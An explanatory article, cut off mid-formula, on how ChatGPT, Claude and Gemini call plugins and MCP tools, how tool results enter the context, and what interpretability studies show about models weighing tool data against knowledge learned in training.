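# How ChatGPT and Similar Assistants Use Plugins and Combine Their Results with What the Model Already Knows

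## What plugins are and why assistants use them

A plugin is an outside service that a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can call while it answers a question. A travel company might supply one that searches hotel rooms, a software firm might supply one that does mathematics, and an employer might supply one that searches its own files. The assistant sends the service a request, receives data, and writes an answer that combines that data with what its language model learned in training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, introduced plugins under that name in March 2023, dropped them a year later, and revived the name in 2026 for a broader kind of package. Its competitors offer much the same thing under other names.

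### How a language model produces text

The part of an assistant that writes is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Engineers call these fragments tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. An answer of three hundred words takes several hundred such rounds. Each round computes

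P(next token | context, weights)

and, apart from the element of chance in the pick, everything in the answer depends on the two terms on the right.

The weights are the model's internal numbers, typically many billions of them. The developer sets them during training by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting the numbers, a little at a time, so that its predictions come closer to the words that actually followed. Afterwards the numbers stay fixed while people use the assistant. What they encode about the world goes by the name of parametric knowledge, or memory for short. (ChatGPT's Memory feature is something else: it stores notes about a user as text.)

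The context is all the text the model takes as input when it computes the next token. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any file the user has attached and, once a plugin has run, the data it returned.

A language model can name the capital of Portugal from its weights alone, but tonight's price for a double room in Lisbon did not exist when its training ended. If a user asks for that price, the model can still produce a plausible one unless it has been trained to decline.

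One problem is that a model's training text stops at some date, so its information becomes outdated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that when web browsing returned on 27 September 2023, the assistant no longer had to rely on data from before September 2021. Without browsing, ChatGPT's information was two years old. Releasing a newer model narrows the gap, but it then starts growing again.

Parametric knowledge is also general. The same weights serve every user, so they hold nothing about one person's calendar or one firm's current price list unless those were in the training text. Parametric knowledge is sometimes wrong, too, because training rewards likely text, and likely text is not always true. The model usually gets a fact right if it appeared thousands of times in the training text, but it may blend a fact that appeared only twice, such as the date of a minor court ruling, with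 similar facts and state the result just as fluently. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations. Developers have made them rarer with further training but have not eliminated them.

A language model also cannot act on its own, however much it knows. OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the product, that the only thing a language model can do unaided is "emit text". A model can write "book a table for two at seven", but another program has to make the booking.

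### What a plugin adds

That other program is the host, the assistant's software apart from the language model inside it. The host assembles the context, runs the model, and checks the output for requests to outside services. Each operation the model can request is a tool, and a plugin usually offers several. A travel plugin might have separate tools for searching hotels, fetching a hotel's cancellation terms, and making a booking.

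Suppose a user with such a plugin asks for a quiet double room in Lisbon on Friday for under 150 euros. The host has already put a description of the available tools in the context. The model writes a short structured message, the tool call, which names "search hotels" and gives the city, date and price limit. The host sends this to the travel company's server, which looks up its rooms and returns a tool result, perhaps twenty hotels with prices. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so that the model can write an answer containing real rooms.

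The prices in that answer come from the tool result. A remark that one of the hotels is on a noisy street may well come from the model's weights, since the travel company's data might not mention noise. Both kinds of statement appear in the same paragraph and look alike to the reader.

A booking works the same way, except that the server also makes the reservation as well as sending data back. For a calculation, ordinary software computes the result by fixed rules, so its accuracy does not depend on the model predicting the right digits, though the model still has to set up the calculation correctly.

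None of this changes the model's weights. OpenAI says on its current help page about connected services that ChatGPT can use information from them "as context" for its responses. If the model receives Friday's hotel prices in one conversation, it will not have them in a new one unless something supplies them again. The Memory feature can do that, since it may save details from a connected service and supply them as text later. OpenAI may also train future models on such information from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. It does not do so by default for business and education customers.

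### From the 2023 plugins to the 2026 plugins

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, nine days after it gave the service's paying subscribers access to GPT-4, then its latest model. Twelve outside companies had built the first plugins, including the travel sites Expedia and KAYAK, the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, the mathematics software firm Wolfram, and Zapier, which links office programs to one another.

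OpenAI ran two more plugins itself. One was a web browser that found pages through Microsoft's Bing search and could read them but not submit forms. The other, the code interpreter, ran Python programs inside a sealed environment with no internet connection. The company also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which any organization could run on its own documents. The plugin searched the organization's files, notes or emails for the passages most relevant to a question and added them to the ChatGPT session as context.

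OpenAI first gave access through a waiting list. On 12 May 2023 it began opening browsing and third-party plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who could choose plugins from a store. It switched browsing off on 3 July after finding that the feature sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page on request, and restored it in late September.

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, a successor to plugins. These were versions of ChatGPT that users could set up for a particular purpose with their own instructions and reference files. OpenAI opened a store for them in January 2024. A custom GPT could reach outside services through actions, which OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* defines as connections to external APIs that the builder specifies. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.

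OpenAI then closed the 2023 plugins in two steps. From 19 March 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and on 9 April existing plugin conversations ended. A notice on OpenAI's community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, gives both dates and links to the company's help article on the closure. Zapier gave its customers the same dates.

Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. OpenAI's public explanation for ending them, quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, was that GPTs now did everything plugins did and more. Both remarks are about demand and features, not the accuracy of answers that drew on plugins.

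Until late 2024, each assistant connected to services in its own way, so a company that wanted to work with several had to build a separate connection for each. OpenAI had predicted in its launch post that open standards would emerge. Its competitor Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced the one that took hold, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. MCP standardizes how services describe their tools, receive calls and return results.

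OpenAI's next attempt to connect ChatGPT to outside services used the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On 6 October 2025, in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK*, the company presented apps, each of which connects ChatGPT to one service. On 17 December, in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), it invited any developer to submit an app, asked for the details of each app's MCP connection, and opened a directory where users could browse apps.

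More than 300 app integrations existed at the end of March 2026, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) described a slow start in which apps were hard to find and partner companies limited what their own apps could do.

That same month, OpenAI started using the name "plugin" again. The *Plugin UI changelog* records that developers could now distribute approved apps as plugins, at first only in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. On 9 July 2026, the company replaced ChatGPT's app directory with a plugin directory and kept existing app connections in place.

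The term "plugin" covers more in 2026 than it did in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can now combine one or more apps with skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, and with extensions such as forms and interactive panels. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to no outside service. These add instructions to the context but no fresh data, so having a plugin installed does not necessarily mean that an answer uses current information.

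In 2023, users chose which plugins to enable when they began a conversation. ChatGPT now uses any installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant, although users can still ask for one by name. Someone who installed a plugin months ago may therefore get an answer based partly on its data without thinking about the plugin.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and directing the people who built them toward plugins. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes the first stage, when personal accounts could no longer create new GPTs but business and education customers still could. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI ended creation for most Enterprise customers. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, with an extension to 11 February 2027 for some government and other approved workspaces.

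Other assistants use different names for plugins. Anthropic calls Claude's version connectors, lists them in a directory, and lets users add any service that supports MCP. Google calls Gemini's version Connected Apps, and *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026) announced additions such as Ticketmaster and, in the UK, OpenTable. Microsoft's Copilot also has connectors, which give it access to mail, calendars and stored files.

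The models have changed more than the names. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to the forum thread *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*. Developers could keep using it through the API until 23 October 2026, the last day set in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. By November, it was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. ChatGPT's ordinary chat moved to GPT-6 models in October.

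An error rate measured on GPT-4 describes a model that people can no longer choose in ChatGPT, and a newer model may do better or worse on the same test. But the basic arrangement is the same as in 2023. The host puts a description of the tools into the context, the model writes a request, and the result comes back as more context. An early experiment can therefore still show where that arrangement is liable to fail, even if its error rates are out of date.

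### OpenAI's 2023 case for plugins

When OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, it compared them to "eyes and ears" for a language model because they could supply information too recent, too personal or too specific to be in the training data. It wrote that plugins could potentially address several known problems of language models, including hallucinations. Answers could cite outside evidence, and users could follow the references to check an answer's accuracy and decide how much to trust it. OpenAI hoped this might also reduce overreliance, the habit of accepting an assistant's answers without checking them. Its launch post also warned of new risks, including misuse of the data users send to a plugin.

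The wording was careful ("potential", "potentially"), and the reasoning behind it is sound but incomplete. A model with Friday's prices in its context is less likely to make them up. But this helps only if the model requests the data, even when it could produce a fluent answer without them, the service returns correct data, and the model reports them accurately. When the tool result and the model's memory disagree, the answer also has to follow whichever is right, which won't always be the tool result.

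OpenAI's example of how users could check an answer was the browser, which showed the sites it had visited and cited its sources, so a reader could open the page and compare. A figure from a company's private database may come with no page to open, and a reader who can't tell which sentences came from the database won't know what to look up. OpenAI published no error rates with the announcement, for answers with or without plugins.

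## How a plugin is called and how its result comes back

The Lisbon hotel search can show each step of a call in more detail. This time the user wants a room for two people on Friday night, under 150 euros and near the Gulbenkian museum. The example is invented and its messages are simplified, but the order of events follows OpenAI's developer documentation.

### What the model receives before the call

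Before the model can request a hotel search, the host has to find out what the plugin offers. It sends the travel company's server a standard request, `tools/list`, and the server returns one entry per tool. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts and the type of each. The travel company's list might include these two:

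```
search_hotels
  description:  Use this when the user wants to find a hotel room
                near a given point.
  inputs:       latitude (number), longitude (number),
                check_in (date), nights (number), guests (number),
                max_price_eur (number)

get_total_price
  description:  Use this to get the full price of a stay, with taxes.
  inputs:       hotel_id (text), check_in (date),
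                nights (number), guests (number)
```

The host puts these entries into the context ahead of the conversation. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, the company's name for this process, they go into the system message, the text before the user's first message, in a format the model was trained on. They take up room whether or not the model uses them, and OpenAI charges developers for them as input. The company suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions because models are more accurate with a short list. Developers who need more can use tool search, available from GPT-5.4 onward. The model searches for a suitable tool, and the tool's full description enters the context only if the search finds it.

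The model has only these entries to go on, apart from anything it learned about the travel company in training. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* therefore calls for descriptions that explain when to use a tool. The function-calling guide adds an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. A tool described as "inventory lookup" would probably fail this test, and the model might answer the hotel question from memory instead of calling it.

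### The call

The host now runs the model on the tool entries and the user's request. By default the model can write one tool call, several, or none. In this case it writes one:

```
{
  "tool": "search_hotels",
  "inputs": {
    "latitude": 38.737,
    "longitude": -9.154,
    "check_in": "2026-12-11",
    "nights": 1,
    "guests": 2,
    "max_price_eur": 150
  }
}
```

The model generates the text of a plugin call exactly as it generates prose. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, each message can have a recipient, and the model calls a tool by writing a message with that tool's name in the recipient field. The host then sends the message to the tool instead of displaying it as an answer.

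Most of the inputs come from the user's request, but the model supplied the coordinates from its weights because the user named a museum and the tool accepts only a latitude and longitude. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* gives another example, in which a user asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington. ChatGPT supplies the city's coordinates, sends them to the US weather service to get the right forecast office and grid square, and uses those in a second request to get the forecast.

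So parametric knowledge can affect a plugin-based answer before the plugin returns anything. If the model placed the museum two kilometres too far south, the travel company would return real rooms at correct prices, but in the wrong part of Lisbon and with every distance measured from the wrong point.

The input schema offers little protection here. OpenAI's API has a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema, but this only ensures that the latitude is a number, not that it is the museum's. A better fix is for the travel company to accept the museum's name and look up the location itself. OpenAI similarly advises developers to use ordinary code instead of the model for any work that code can do.

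The host checks the user's permission settings, asks for approval if they require it, and sends the call to the company's server. It can also attach information the model did not write. OpenAI's *Reference* for plugin developers lists the user's language setting and approximate location, as well as anonymized identifiers for the user and the conversation.

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 requires each request to be self-contained. Earlier versions began with an opening exchange between host and server and allowed them to keep a session, but the new version removed both, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. Any copy of a company's server can now handle any request without the copies sharing storage, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement.

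A server that has to link one call to the next, for instance to keep a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model copies into its later calls. If the identifier drops out of the context, the model can no longer reach the basket, though it still exists on the server.

### The reply and the next round

The travel company's server searches its rooms and sends back a result:

```
{
  "content": "Found 2 hotels. Prices exclude the city tourist tax.",
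  "structuredContent": {
    "hotels": [
      { "id": "h204", "name": "Casa Exemplo",
        "price_eur": 128, "distance_m": 900 },
      { "id": "h311", "name": "Hotel Amostra",
        "price_eur": 146, "distance_m": 350 }
    ]
  },
  "_meta": { "photos": "...", "map_data": "..." }
}
```

A call can also fail. If the model had sent a date in the past, the server could return a result marked as an error, with an explanation of what was wrong. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts pass such errors to the model, which can then correct the date and try again. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces another kind of error, which the model is less likely to recover from and the host may not pass on. The server can also request more information, such as whether the guests want one bed or two. The host then collects the answer and repeats the call with the answer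 included.

When the result arrives, the host appends it to the conversation as a new message. Every message has a role that identifies its source, and OpenAI gives this one the role "tool", which also marks any instructions inside it as having no authority. OpenAI's older developer interface uses this label, while the newer one, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calls, uses an item of the type `function_call_output`. Both include the identifier of the call being answered, so the model can match each result to its call when it has made several at once.

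The host then runs the model again on the tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's call and the result. One of the two hotels costs 146 euros before tax and might not be under 150 after tax, so the model makes two calls to `get_total_price`, copying "h204" into one and "h311" into the other. The server returns 136 euros for Casa Exemplo and 154 for Hotel Amostra. The host appends both results and runs the model a third time.

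The whole procedure is a short loop:

```
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains tool calls:
        results = replies from the services
        context = context + output + results
    else:
        show output to the user and stop
```

The loop doesn't require the model to make the second round of calls. The model could have answered after the first result, giving 146 euros as the price of Hotel Amostra. When the third run begins, it has both totals in its context and can write the answer or call another tool.

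### The result is part of the context

The model has no separate channel for tool results. Once the host has appended the hotel list, it is a run of tokens like any other, and the model processes it with the same operation, called attention, that it applies to the user's request. At each position in the text, attention assigns a weight to every token so far and combines information from those tokens in proportion. In its standard form, the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

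w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes from the two positions, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions up to *i*. The tokens of the tool result are among them. When the model is about to write the price of Casa Exemplo, a large weight on the token "136" makes that number the likely continuation.

ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants add a tool's output to the model's context as a routine part of every call, in the line of the loop that appends the results. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) is therefore misleading about these assistants when it contrasts tool outputs with retrieved documents placed in the context and says that tool outputs "bypass the attention mechanism unless explicitly reintroduced". The statement holds only for data that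 the host keeps back, which the model can't use at all. The contrast with retrieved documents also fails, since many plugins do nothing except retrieve documents.

Attention can give a tool result a large weight or hardly any. Cheng and colleagues also write that the model must accept a tool's output as it stands, but their paper reports that models sometimes put their memory ahead of a tool. Tool results reach the model by the same route as documents, so the many experiments on how models treat documents that contradict their training are relevant to plugins, although a model may still respond differently to text labelled as a tool result.

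### How the 2023 plugins did it

The 2023 plugins used the same loop but had different documentation. A company published two files, a manifest and an OpenAPI specification. The manifest gave the plugin's name and description twice, once for people and once for the model. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, the description for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The manifest linked to the specification, which described the plugin's web service in a standard format, listing the addresses that accept requests, the inputs each one needs and the form of the reply. ChatGPT placed documentation for every enabled plugin in the context.

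In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison describes a plugin he had working within a day of the announcement. It connected ChatGPT to a database hosted with Datasette, his program for publishing data online. In the description for the model, Willison asked for queries in the dialect of SQLite, a widely used database program, and warned several times against a command that Datasette doesn't support.

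When Willison asked which Datasette plugins were most popular, ChatGPT wrote a query that sorted them by stars and kept the top five. The server returned five short records, and ChatGPT turned them into a readable list. Willison could click a small arrow to see the query. He also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to load the manifest only once, so he had to put up a new copy of the plugin whenever he changed the description.

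GPT actions, which followed in late 2023, kept this approach of describing an API to the model. MCP replaced it with tool entries that developers write for models in the first place. An entry can include an output schema, which specifies the form of the result. If a tool has one, the server must return data that fit it, and the host should check that they do. Such a check would catch a hotel with no price but would let a wrong price through. (OpenAPI files could describe replies too. Willison's described his only as a list of objects.)

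An entry can also have annotations, which indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or might delete some. The Model Context Protocol specification tells hosts not to rely on annotations from servers they don't trust, since the server's owner writes them. The tool list can change after installation. A server can notify the host of a change, and the host then requests the new list.

MCP servers can also supply general instructions that cover all their tools. ChatGPT has used these since May 2026, according to OpenAI's changelog, and the company advises developers to put the essentials in the first 512 characters. The travel company could use them to tell the model that search prices exclude tax and that it should get the total before recommending a hotel. This would be more reliable than mentioning tax in the search result, because the model would have the advice before its first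 call.

The reply has changed too. In 2023 Willison's server returned one block of data, and ChatGPT passed the model as much of it as would fit. A server can now send some data to the model and other data to the user's screen.

### The three parts of a result

A plugin can display an interactive panel inside the conversation, such as a map with the hotels marked on it. The result in the Lisbon example has three parts because the model and the panel need different things. OpenAI documents them as follows for ChatGPT:

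| Part | In the Lisbon example | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| `structuredContent` | Hotel names, prices, distances | Model and panel |
| `content` | The sentence with the note about tax | Model and panel |
| `_meta` | Photos and map data | Panel only |

Keeping `_meta` away from the model saves space in the context, since map data would take up room without helping the model choose a hotel. But the user may then be looking at something the model never received. If the user asked whether the pool in the second photo was indoors, the model wouldn't have the photo and would have to call another tool or guess.

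According to OpenAI's documentation, the model receives both `content` and `structuredContent`. The documentation for MCP Apps gives a different rule. MCP Apps, introduced in a January post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is an extension of the protocol that lets developers build panels for assistants that support it. An early version of the protocol's developers' guide, *MCP Apps Patterns*, stated that the model does not receive `structuredContent`. The later version says that the model receives it only when `content` is empty.

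Anthropic engineers Olivier Chafik and Anton Pidkuiko gave the same rule in a 2026 talk, which the Agentic AI Foundation summarized in *Anthropic's Lessons from Building MCP Apps*. The reason is again to save space, since a table of several hundred rows can go to the panel while the model gets a one-line summary.

The later guide attributes its rule to the core MCP standard, but the standard's page on tools doesn't specify which part the model must get. A proposal to settle this has been on hold since the maintainers deferred it in May 2026.

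### What developers found when they tested it

Developers who tested the assistants often got a result that matched neither set of documentation. One of them, in the OpenAI forum thread *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, describes a tool that returned both parts, each containing values a model could not guess. ChatGPT's answers consistently used the values in `structuredContent` and not those in `content`.

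Jim Beno, a user of the code editor Cursor, describes his more careful version of this test in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* (2026). His server put a different random code in each part, and he asked the model to repeat every code it had received. In August 2026, the ChatGPT desktop app, the Claude desktop app and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, all passed on `structuredContent` in preference to `content`, while Cursor passed on only `content`.

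A model that repeats a random code must have received it. A missing code is weaker evidence that the model didn't receive it, because the model might have left it out. But Beno got the same pattern from Cursor in five runs with three models, so an oversight is unlikely.

Source code supports his finding about OpenAI. In *Structured Content vs Content*, the developer olaservo (2026) read the code of 19 open-source clients, the programs that pass MCP results to a model. By June, OpenAI's Codex was sending the model `structuredContent` whenever a result contained it. Since the code matches the results of two tests, the documentation is probably wrong about what the versions examined did. OpenAI could change this behavior in any update.

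The evidence on Claude is harder to reconcile. Beno's tests contradict the rule that Anthropic's engineers presented. FutureSearch, a company whose server returns large tables to Claude, agrees with the engineers and reports that only `content` enters the model's context. The accounts may describe different dates or different versions of Claude, so a developer can't safely assume either rule.

There is no agreed practice among the other clients. Ten of the 19 that olaservo examined send only `content`, four prefer `structuredContent`, four send both, and one sends both but can fall back on `structuredContent` when `content` is empty. Applied to the travel company's first reply, these rules give the model quite different information:

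| What the host passes on | What the model has | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | Hotels, prices and the tax note | It requests the totals |
| `structuredContent` only | Hotels and prices | It recommends Hotel Amostra at 146 euros, though the stay costs 154 |
| `content` only | "Found 2 hotels" and the tax note | It has no hotel to name, and may try again, give up or invent one |

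In each row the travel company's server sent exactly the same correct reply.

The company can avoid the problem by putting all the important information in both parts. The MCP specification recommends something similar, a text copy of the structured data in `content`. But hosts that pass on both parts then put the same data in the context twice, which is a lot of repetition for a table like the one in olaservo's example, with 250 rows and nine columns.

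OpenAI's sample code doesn't take this precaution. A sample tool that lists projects puts the records in `structuredContent` and only the number of projects in `content`, so a host that passes on `content` alone would give the model only the count. Another sample, which lists saved recipes, leaves `content` empty. When Beno tried that arrangement in Cursor, the model received nothing, although Cursor displayed the full data. A Cursor representative replied that this was a bug and that the company was working on it, but gave no date for a fix. A user who opened the tool's card would see the right data and could reasonably assume that the model had used it.

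Most plugins probably escape these problems. olaservo's companion survey, *What MCP clients forward to the model*, found that 22 popular MCP servers overwhelmingly send only `content`. Nearly every host passes `content` on to the model. The few servers that fill both parts do so mainly to drive a panel, so the risk is greatest for plugins with maps, tables and charts.

### How Claude and Gemini receive results

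Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a different message format. Claude calls a tool by producing a `tool_use` block, which contains an identifier, the tool's name and the inputs. Claude then stops, and the developer's software runs the tool and returns a `tool_result` block. Anthropic's interface has no separate "tool" role, so the result goes inside a message with the role "user", and the block's label distinguishes it from what the person typed.

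When a developer connects an MCP server directly through Anthropic's interface, the blocks are called `mcp_tool_use` and `mcp_tool_result`, and the first also includes the server's name. The sample result in Anthropic's *MCP connector* has a `content` part and no `structuredContent`. The developer's software doesn't have to return anything for the tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers.

The clearest evidence of how Google handles results is the code of Gemini CLI, an open-source program for using Gemini from a command line. According to olaservo, Gemini CLI sends the model only `content`. If a server has filled only `structuredContent`, the program first copies that data into `content`, which avoids the loss that Beno found in Cursor. The Gemini app is closed software and may work differently.

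### When a result is too long

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a plugin can return more than is useful. The simplest solution is to cut the result off. Anthropic limits one tool result in Claude's web and desktop apps to about 150,000 characters, enough for 500 hotel listings of 300 characters each. Claude Code has a default limit of 25,000 tokens, which users can change.

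On his first day with the 2023 plugins, Willison several times saw ChatGPT look something up in his database and then give an invented answer. This tended to happen when the query returned a lot of text, such as the full contents of tutorials. He suspected that ChatGPT was cutting off the data without notice and that the model was making up the missing part, but he couldn't see the context to confirm this.

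The problem continued after the 2023 plugins. In a later OpenAI forum thread, *Tool response truncation on MCP connector responses that previously worked*, a developer reported that ChatGPT had started cutting short the replies from a server that had not changed. The server's search tool needed filters from a catalogue that the model had to fetch first. With only part of the catalogue, the model could no longer write a valid search. Another developer replied that a shopping assistant had stopped working for the same reason. The first developer asked whether OpenAI had documented a limit.

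Developers can keep a result from being cut off at an arbitrary point by returning less data. FutureSearch's server sends the model a preview containing the number of rows, the column names and one page of data, along with directions for getting more pages and a link to the complete table. The user's panel gets the data for display.

If the user asks for an average over all the rows, the model can write a short program that downloads the table from the link and calculates the average, so that only the program's output has to enter the context. If the model relied on the preview instead, it would average only one page. The preview can also vary in length, because the server silently returns fewer rows when they contain long passages of text.

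Large files often bypass the model. The Model Context Protocol guide for MCP Apps describes how a panel can load a PDF in pieces of up to 500 kilobytes, using a tool that the host hides from the model. The user can read the whole document on screen without any of it entering the model's context.

The panel can send updates to the model. The PDF viewer that Anthropic's engineers demonstrated sends the current page number and a picture of the page. According to the Agentic AI Foundation summary, only the latest update goes to the model, together with the user's next message. If someone reads page 3, turns to page 40 and then asks about "the table earlier on", the model may not have the page they mean unless the plugin also has a tool for fetching it.

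A plugin result that fits in the model's context when it arrives can drop out later. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, OpenAI's software removes part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. The company acknowledges that users may not know this has happened or which parts the model still has. After a long discussion of restaurants, the person looking for a hotel in Lisbon could still see the list of hotels on the screen even though it was no longer in the context.

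## How the model combines a result with what it learned in training

The model combines a plugin's data with its own knowledge as it predicts each token, using both the context and its weights. No separate program merges the two. In the Lisbon answer, the model may give almost all the probability to a number from the tool result at one position, and a few words later to a word that appears nowhere in the context.

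### The Lisbon answer, statement by statement

Suppose the model writes this:

> Casa Exemplo is the best fit for Friday night. It costs 136 euros with taxes, under your limit. It is 900 metres from the Gulbenkian museum, about eleven minutes on foot. Hotel Amostra is closer but costs 154 euros. The streets around the museum are fairly quiet at night. The museum closes on Tuesdays, so you could visit on Saturday morning.

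The example is invented, so the origin of each statement is known:

| Statement | Origin |
|---|---|
| Casa Exemplo costs 136 euros with taxes | Copied from the plugin |
| That is under the limit | Inferred from the plugin's price and the user's request |
| It is 900 metres from the museum | Copied, but measured from coordinates the model supplied from memory |
| The walk takes about eleven minutes | Inferred from the plugin's distance and a walking speed from memory |
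| Hotel Amostra is closer | Inferred from two distances in the plugin's data |
| It comes to 154 euros | Copied from the plugin |
| Casa Exemplo is the best fit | Inferred from the prices and distances |
| The streets are quiet at night | Memory |
| The museum closes on Tuesdays | Memory |
| Saturday morning is possible | Inferred from the closing day in memory and the user's date |

Only three of the ten statements are copied directly, and one of those depends on a location the model remembered from training. If the museum had changed its closing day after training ended, the last piece of advice could be wrong even if every plugin call had succeeded. Labeling the statements in a real answer would be partly guesswork, because a figure can appear in both the tool result and the training text.

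In this answer, the result doesn't conflict with what the model learned in training. But if the training text had included an old web page that listed Casa Exemplo at 95 euros, the context would support "136" as the price and the weights would support "95". Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

### Copying against recall

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have traced this competition in open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Their method depends on the way a model is built. It consists of a stack of layers, and at each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the list:

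xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here *a* is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and *m* is the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time and appears to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The attention block has several parts called heads, each with its own attention weights. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can calculate how much a single head's output raised one token's score relative to another's.

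*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested a simple conflict between a prompt and what a model learned in training. The prompt stated "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. Pairing every country with every other country's capital produced 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, gave the false city 26% of the time and the true one 43%. It was more likely to give the true capital if the country appeared often in its training text. Larger models also relied more on memory.

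Pythia-1.4b has 384 attention heads, and Yu and colleagues found one that mainly promoted the capital the model had memorized in training. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the city from the context 86.2% of the time and the true capital only 4% of the time. Getting the model to favor the true capital was harder, and the best setting raised its share only to about 50%. The change also failed on other kinds of facts. The head promoted geographical words, so it did not control the choice between memory and context in general.

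*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied a wider range of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, continued with the false word 96% of the time. Two attention heads accounted for most of the suppression of the false word. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score but did little to raise the score of "Apple". This model therefore gave the answer it had learned in training mainly when something suppressed the copying. When the researchers multiplied by five the attention these two heads gave to the false word, true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

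Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in this result when they replicated it in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. GPT-2 small gave the true answer unaided for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original paper described all of them as facts the model could complete. The main findings held after they removed the faulty prompts. But when they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), true answers rose from 5% to almost 50% with no change to the heads. Much of the copying had come from the model finishing a sentence it had just read. A plugin's data seldom has the same wording as the sentence the model is about to write, so the original prompts probably overstate how strongly a tool result influences the answer.

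The replication team also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and larger model from Meta, and found no small group of heads that determined the outcome. Adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traces how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process a conflict between the context and the model's memory of its training. In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks add information to each name in the text. Attention then carries the question to the last position, where the model will write its answer. In the later layers, some attention heads bring in the fact from memory while others bring in the word from the context, and the conflict arises where the two are combined. In eight open models, switching off the context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off the memory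 heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

They also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one true and one false. It chose the one that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, by copying the true word from the context instead of recalling it. Copying and recall can therefore work together. In the Lisbon answer, the model might copy a price from the tool result while its memory of training text that agreed with that price made the price more probable.

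The neat division into memory heads and context heads has not held up well. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked the heads of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, by how strongly they favoured the context when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the contradiction came in a fluent paragraph. Adjustments that worked individually also interfered with each other when combined. Switching off one head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off three raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14.

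The more recent *Simulated Adoption* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) examines the residual stream as a whole. It uses questions that three open models answered correctly until a false statement in the prompt changed the answer. The false statement moved the residual stream almost at right angles to the direction of the true answer. The average cosines were between −0.06 and −0.15, where −1 would have meant that the statement directly cancelled the fact. Zhang and Lin conclude that the model keeps the fact but bypasses it. Their measurements are evidence against direct cancellation, but they only weakly support any particular mechanism, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

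The closest of these experiments to a commercial assistant is by Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, who used four open models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The team ran each question with and without a contradicting passage, averaged the residual stream over many questions in each condition, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a single direction, *v*. They then added a multiple of it at one layer, at the last position of the prompt:

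h′ = h + αv

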